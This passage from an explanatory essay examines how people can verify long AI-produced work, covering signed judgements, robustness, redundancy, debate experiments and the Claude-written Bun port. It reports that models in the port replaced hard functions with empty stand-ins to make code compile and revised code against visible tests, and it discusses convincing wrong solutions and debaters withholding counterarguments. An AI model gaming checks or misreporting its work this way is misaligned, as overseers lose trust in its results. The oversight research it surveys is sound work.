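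Suppose the lawyer signs each judgement together with the question it answers. The prover collects all 1,000 signed judgements and uses an ordinary succinct argument to show that every signature is valid and that the judgements lead to the claimed result. The verifier needs nothing from the lawyer except the public key, and its running time grows only with the length of the claim and the logarithm of the computation's length.

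Signing the answers avoids the impossibility theorem because a dishonest prover can no longer change the answer about clause 412 without forging the lawyer's signature on "approved". Forging it takes an impractical amount of computing power if the signature scheme is secure. The method works for every computation, robust or not, and needs no rival prover.

The lawyer saves no time, however, because the honest prover still has to ask the lawyer every question. People who rely on the contract later, such as a bank or a court, do save time, because they can check it without asking the lawyer again. Signed judgements can also be reused when the same clause appears in another contract, as long as the question contains everything the judgement depended on.

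In return, the verifier has to trust the signer. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret. The signer could be trusted hardware that looks up each answer in a database, or the laboratory that ran a drug test. A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer checked the answer, since a lawyer can sign a document without reading it.

A prover could also exploit inconsistent judges by submitting clause 412 every day until a tired lawyer approved it, then using only that answer. To prevent this, the signer would have to keep a list of past questions and their answers, and return the original answer whenever a question came up again.

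Chiesa and colleagues also proved that without signatures, some computations on confidential data can't be verified by any method that keeps the data hidden, even in a debate and even if the verifier does as much work as the computation requires. Signatures make such verification possible, because the prover can show that they are valid without revealing the questions.

### Which tasks are robust?

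A result that averages many separate judgements can be robust, but only if it isn't close. If 5,010 of the 10,000 letters are clear, changing ten answers removes the majority, so the result is robust only for ε below 0.1%, and the verifier would have to ask more than 2,000 questions.

Chen and colleagues require the computation to be robust on every input. No majority vote meets this requirement, because some inputs produce a near tie. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question, but the verifier doesn't normally know the true answers, so it can't tell whether the vote was close.

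It can deal with this by demanding a margin, for example by accepting the claim about the letters only if the prover's record shows at least 60% of them to be clear. If fewer than half really are, more than 10% of the recorded answers must be false, and 60 questions will almost certainly expose one. The company can't use this method to defend a figure of 55%, even if that figure is true.

Reviewing a program with one fatal line is not a robust computation, because one wrong judgement about that line changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". A computation is also not robust if everything depends on an early answer. If a lawyer starts a review by deciding which country's law applies, a mistake there can lead to the wrong conclusion even if the lawyer answers every later question correctly.

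The research's motivating examples show how demanding the condition is. Chen and colleagues begin with a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so a single wrong judgement can matter. Guan and colleagues describe an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. One email may be enough to prove bribery, so a dishonest prover could hide the crime by lying about that email alone.

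### Can redundancy make a task robust?

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question, could make many tasks robust. They leave open the question of when this succeeds.

It doesn't save any questions for the contract. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, and each clause needs a majority. If they would all reject clause 412, a dishonest prover has to falsify 51 of their answers, which is only about 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. To find a false one with reasonable probability, the verifier would need to ask roughly 4,000 questions, when it could have asked one lawyer about all 1,000 clauses.

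More lawyers wouldn't help. With m clauses and r lawyers for each, the prover has to falsify about r/2 answers out of mr, which is a fraction of

1/(2m)

whatever r is. Asking several people does protect against their own accidental mistakes. If each lawyer misjudges 5% of clauses independently, a majority of five misjudges only about 0.1%. But it gives a dishonest prover no more trouble than before, because the prover can concentrate its lies on one clause.

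Redundancy works against a dishonest prover only if each clause affects a large share of the questions. The verifier could ask the lawyer whether a random half of the contract contains an unacceptable clause. If clause 412 is the only bad one, the answer is "yes" for about half of these questions, so a few of them would expose it, much as Freivalds' test exposes a single wrong entry in a matrix. But the lawyer has to read 500 clauses to answer each question.

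Redundancy is more useful when the evidence already comes in many independent pieces. In the earlier example, where 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, a prover would have to misreport at least 100 of them to reverse the conclusion. A verifier who had experts check a dozen studies would have a good chance of catching this. Chen and colleagues call for experiments to learn which realistic tasks are like this. They also note that their protocols don't apply to tasks that people don't know how to break into steps, because the verifier needs a description of the whole computation.

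## Which assumptions human reviewers could meet

Every fast method of checking long work relies on some of these conditions:

1. Someone has stated what counts as correct.
2. The work divides into steps small enough to judge alone.
3. The reviewer can open the work at any place for the same small cost.
4. The author can't change the work after learning the questions.
5. The author can't predict the questions.
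6. A false claim produces many errors, or a few errors do little harm.
7. The judge is reliable.
8. A capable, honest rival is looking for errors.

No method needs all eight assumptions. Debate can expose a single hidden error but needs a rival. Spot checks can be done without one, though the questions must be unpredictable.

### A software port and two research papers

Two projects from 2026 show how people check AI work that is too long or too difficult to check in the ordinary way. In May, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 copies of the model worked at once and finished in 11 days. The change added just over a million lines, and he relied mainly on three kinds of check:

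- Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one operating system they make about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and he skipped or deleted none.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and their only job was to find faults.
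- Sumner read the translation rules and much of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side.

Nineteen regressions, or faults that the old version didn't have, turned up later, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent.

The other project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Two papers are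 too few to show how often agents fail, but the project does show that judging an agent's research takes a lot of work.

### A criterion, and steps that stand alone

The Bun port had a nearly complete criterion for correctness, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. A formal proof also has one, once people have agreed on the statement. A contract may lack one, because it should serve the client's interests, which the client may never have written down.

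Reviewers have no settled criterion for judging research papers. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and repeated the experiment in 2021. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Work can meet a clear criterion at every step and still not do what the task intended. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied AI models that reach correct answers to science problems by shortcuts. A model may, for example, find a number by bisection (repeatedly halving the range that contains it) when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a checker that looks for wrong steps finds nothing. When the researchers used such a checker to detect shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. Models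 asked to look for shortcuts directly also disagreed with each other. Out of the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

The agents' research papers had a similar problem. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the papers honest. A person checking the sentences one at a time might have accepted most of them, but would have missed the human graders' objection that the experiments were too small, and the examples too carefully picked, to support an interesting conclusion.

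Splitting up an argument can also hide an error. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate to keep an AI system safe. They warn that an argument may use a term in different senses in different parts. Each part can then be true while the conclusion is false, and a person who judges only one part won't notice. For example, a contract might count subsidiaries as "affiliates" in one clause and exclude them in another. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that some of what researchers know comes from long experience and that nobody could break it down into steps.

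Clear writing makes work easier to check only if the author isn't trying to deceive the reader. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. People working under time pressure then judged its solutions more accurately. But when the researchers trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, people became worse at judging those. Clear writing is also hard to get on request. Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to make their papers more readable, but the graders still gave them only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

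### What it costs to start in the middle

In the theory, looking at one place counts as one query, but a person may also have to read whatever that place depends on. Suppose a reviewer samples 20 one-page passages from a 300-page report, and each depends on ten other pages. If no two passages share any of those pages, the reviewer has to read 220 pages, nearly three-quarters of the report. If all 20 depend on the same ten pages of definitions, the reviewer has to read only 30. Random sampling therefore suits a contract with one set of definitions better than a long argument in which every chapter builds on the one before.

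Reviewers often need little context to check code. In one review of the Bun port, Claude found from the changed lines alone that the program would free memory while a library was still using it. Finding other faults requires background knowledge. In Zig, a check called "assert" always runs the code inside it. Rust removes a similar check, "debug_assert", from the version that users receive, along with any code inside it. One translated line that had necessary work inside this check looked like a faithful copy and worked in the developers' version, but a feature broke in some users' projects.

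Grading the research papers required both context and knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading one in depth takes days and needs experts on its exact question.

### Fixed work and unpredictable questions

A reviewer can easily prevent an author from changing finished work by keeping a copy or publishing its hash, and can just as easily choose pages at random. If the reviewer also asks follow-up questions, a developer can rewind an AI model between them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce this rewinding.

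Holding the work fixed doesn't stop an author from making many attempts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many to a conference and report only the acceptances. If each bad paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Micali's certificates have the same weakness, but he could make the error rate of each attempt tiny. Conference reviewers can't, but they could require authors to register every attempt.

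The author must not be able to predict the questions, and test suites usually don't meet this condition. The models that ported Bun could see the tests and kept revising the code until every test passed. Earlier, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests were too weak to justify the change. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust a test suite that missed so many faults in the old code to catch those in a million new lines. He calls the new lines unreviewed, which is unfair, since two models read every line and Sumner read many of them. But he is right about the tests. Sumner himself says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, which the tests had missed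 or at least hadn't kept out of that release.

After the merge, Sumner's team added fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs and checks for failures. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers, which interpret files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Unlike the test suite, a fuzzer tests the code on inputs that the author hasn't seen. But fuzzers are mainly good at detecting crashes, not wrong answers. To find wrong answers, a reviewer could run the old and new versions on the same random inputs and investigate every difference.

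Random selection keeps an author from predicting which pages a reviewer will check, but the author may still know which errors reviewers tend to miss. For example, if reviewers rarely question confident citations, an author can put a false one on every page, and the reviewer will probably miss it whichever pages are selected.

### When a few errors matter

A PCP encodes a formal proof so that a single error shows up on most of the pages. Nobody knows how to encode ordinary prose this way, so reviewers who sample it will miss rare errors.

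Buhl and colleagues argue that a small share of wrong answers shouldn't cause great harm in the setting their safety case covers. In that setting, an AI agent does research for the company that made it, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The company resets the data centre after each question and keeps training the agent as it works. Buhl and colleagues would still treat a finished research paper more strictly, repeating the debate about it several times and using the paper only if it passes every time.

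The Bun team could tolerate 19 regressions because users could report them and the team could release a corrected version. Correcting a signed contract requires the other party's consent, which may be expensive to get. Even software fixes can come too late, since an attacker may exploit a security hole before anyone reports it.

### The arithmetic of unreliable judges

In the theory, the oracle is never wrong, but human reviewers are. If the reviewers err independently, asking several of them helps. Suppose five reviewers each judge a question wrongly 20% of the time. A majority is wrong when at least three of them err, which has probability

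10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%.

This no longer holds if the reviewers share a misconception. Suppose they all get the same 10% of questions wrong, and err independently on about 11% of the rest. Each reviewer is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but the majority of five is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

A rule that rejects work after a single flag can reject almost all flawless work, because reviewers sometimes flag sound items. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random items from flawless work and has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The reviewer will raise six false alarms on average, and the chance of raising none is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%.

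Allowing some flags solves the problem only when errors are common. If 10% of the items are bad and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer will raise about 29 flags instead of six, and a limit of 15 will nearly always give the right verdict. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer will raise about eight flags, too few to distinguish from six. The reviewer would have to check roughly 4,000 items to tell such work from flawless work with 95% reliability.

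Having a second reviewer examine every flag takes much less work, because it adds only about six to eight judgements. If this reviewer has the same error rates and errs independently, requiring both to agree cuts the expected number of false alarms from six to 0.12. A rule that rejects work after one confirmed flag then passes flawless work about 89% of the time and catches work with 1% bad items about 87% of the time. In practice, the reviewers' errors may not be independent, because both may misread the same ambiguous sentence and the second may be reluctant to overrule the first.

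Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out when a developer trains a model on many debates, so their safety case mainly requires a limit on systematic error. The developer has to show that people's judgements are rarely wrong in a consistent direction, and that any model imitating those people is accurate too. Trial debates about mathematics could test the judges against known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on other questions. Buhl and colleagues don't know how small the systematic error has to be, and they expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

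A reviewer's error rate can also change during the job. AISI warns that people may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. A manager could mix known faults into the work to keep reviewers alert and count how many they catch. Reviewers who find 24 of 30 planted faults probably catch about 80% of similar ones, though a skilled deceiver may hide faults better than the manager does.

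Tests with planted faults have already shown that paid reviewers miss many of them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

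### Experiments with human judges

People often trust an AI system more than they should. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to judge answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, after telling them it was right most of the time but not always. In one study of 192 participants, the half who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did no better overall than the rest, although they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In another study, people researched the model's answers online, some with a guide from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. So more time and web access are not enough to make someone a good reviewer.

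Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who asked the model more than once were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the participants' success could have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy wouldn't protect anyone from a dishonest model.

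Debate gives somewhat better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in five experimental conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific development, such as mirror life. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. Others questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

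| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Questioning one adviser brought no improvement, but the other three gains were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes afterwards from individual answers. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain.

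These judges were still far from reliable. People who had read a debate were wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. Even if five such judges erred independently, their majority would be right only about 64% of the time. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only about 28% of their judgements.

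In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also improved people's accuracy, by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

A debater may instead try to exploit people's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classified the reasons judges gave for their decisions. In its small sample, judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were more accurate, but no kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases.

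None of these experiments closely follows the protocols that theorists have analysed. The judges in the experiments weighed two whole arguments, whereas a judge in a doubly-efficient debate checks one disputed step, which people might do much better. According to AISI, no one has tested prover-estimator debate with people. AISI is also not aware of any experiments on how small changes in people's answers affect the result of an oversight protocol.

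### Can AI models judge instead?

Replacing people with AI models would make each judgement much cheaper, but debate doesn't reliably improve the models' accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the COVID-19 study, models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

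Models on a panel also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have added almost nothing.

Discussion can make this worse. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model different beliefs and had them deliberate in groups of three. When the group had to reach agreement, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When agreement was optional, 26% of minority judges with the correct answer gave it up, while 18% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, minority judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones. Groups of seven were no more accurate than groups of three,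 so an organisation that wants a panel of AI judges should choose different models before it adds more copies.

### A rival who can find the error

An AI rival is already useful for some work. The models reviewing the Bun port found many faults that would have crashed the program, but they missed the 19 regressions. They were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they probably shared some of its blind spots.

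The AI reviewers of the research papers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but they listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents spent their effort on the minor ones. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it could recognise a good paper or would reject every paper.

The rival also has to expose the errors it finds. Debate training is supposed to ensure this by rewarding whichever model wins. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might never try some of its best counterarguments, so training would never reward them. A developer would need evidence that this isn't happening, which Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get. Even a rival that exposes every error it finds may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

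The judge's task also becomes harder as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. For the same gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

Contracts often already have a human rival, the other side's lawyer. That lawyer will point out a clause that harms their own client but may stay silent about one that harms you. To catch those clauses, you need someone who gains by finding them, such as a second lawyer paid for each serious fault.

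### Four kinds of work compared

The table applies the eight conditions to four kinds of work. The entries for contracts are estimates based on how contracts work, not experimental results.

| Condition | Formal proof | Bun port | Contract | Open-ended research paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criterion | Yes, the formal statement | Mostly: behave like the old version | Partly, since some aims are unwritten | No, expert panels often disagree |
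| Steps that stand alone | Yes | Often | For some clauses | Rarely |
| Cheap access to any place | Not needed, because software reads it all | For most code | After reading the definitions | No, grading takes days |
| Work fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but failed attempts can stay hidden |
| Unpredictable questions | Not needed | Not for the tests, but for fuzzing | If a program picks the clauses | If a program picks the passages |
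| Many errors, or harmless ones | Not needed | Partly, since the team can fix faults later | Usually not | Depends on who relies on it |
| Reliable judge | Yes, the proof checker | For test results | For routine clauses | Doubtful |
| Capable, honest rival | Not needed | Partly, the reviewing models | The other side's lawyer, on some points | Partly, AI reviewers misjudge what matters |

A formal proof meets the conditions best because software can do all the checking once people have approved the statement. For the other three, software can meet some of the conditions for the reviewer. It can keep an unalterable copy, record every attempt and choose the places to inspect. It can also make each clause easier to read by showing it with the definitions it uses. In a port, it can check any behaviour that the old program defines, and the Rust compiler rejects whole classes of memory errors outside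 the roughly 4% of Bun's code that developers have marked as exempt.

When people review a contract, they still have to state what the client wants and judge the clauses that depend on it. If one bad clause could ruin the deal, they have to read every such clause unless they can rely on a rival to point it out.

Software can do part of the work of reviewing research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied a script that reruns every experiment, so a program could confirm that the reported numbers come from the code. An expert would still have to decide whether the experiments answered the question, and both papers failed on that point.
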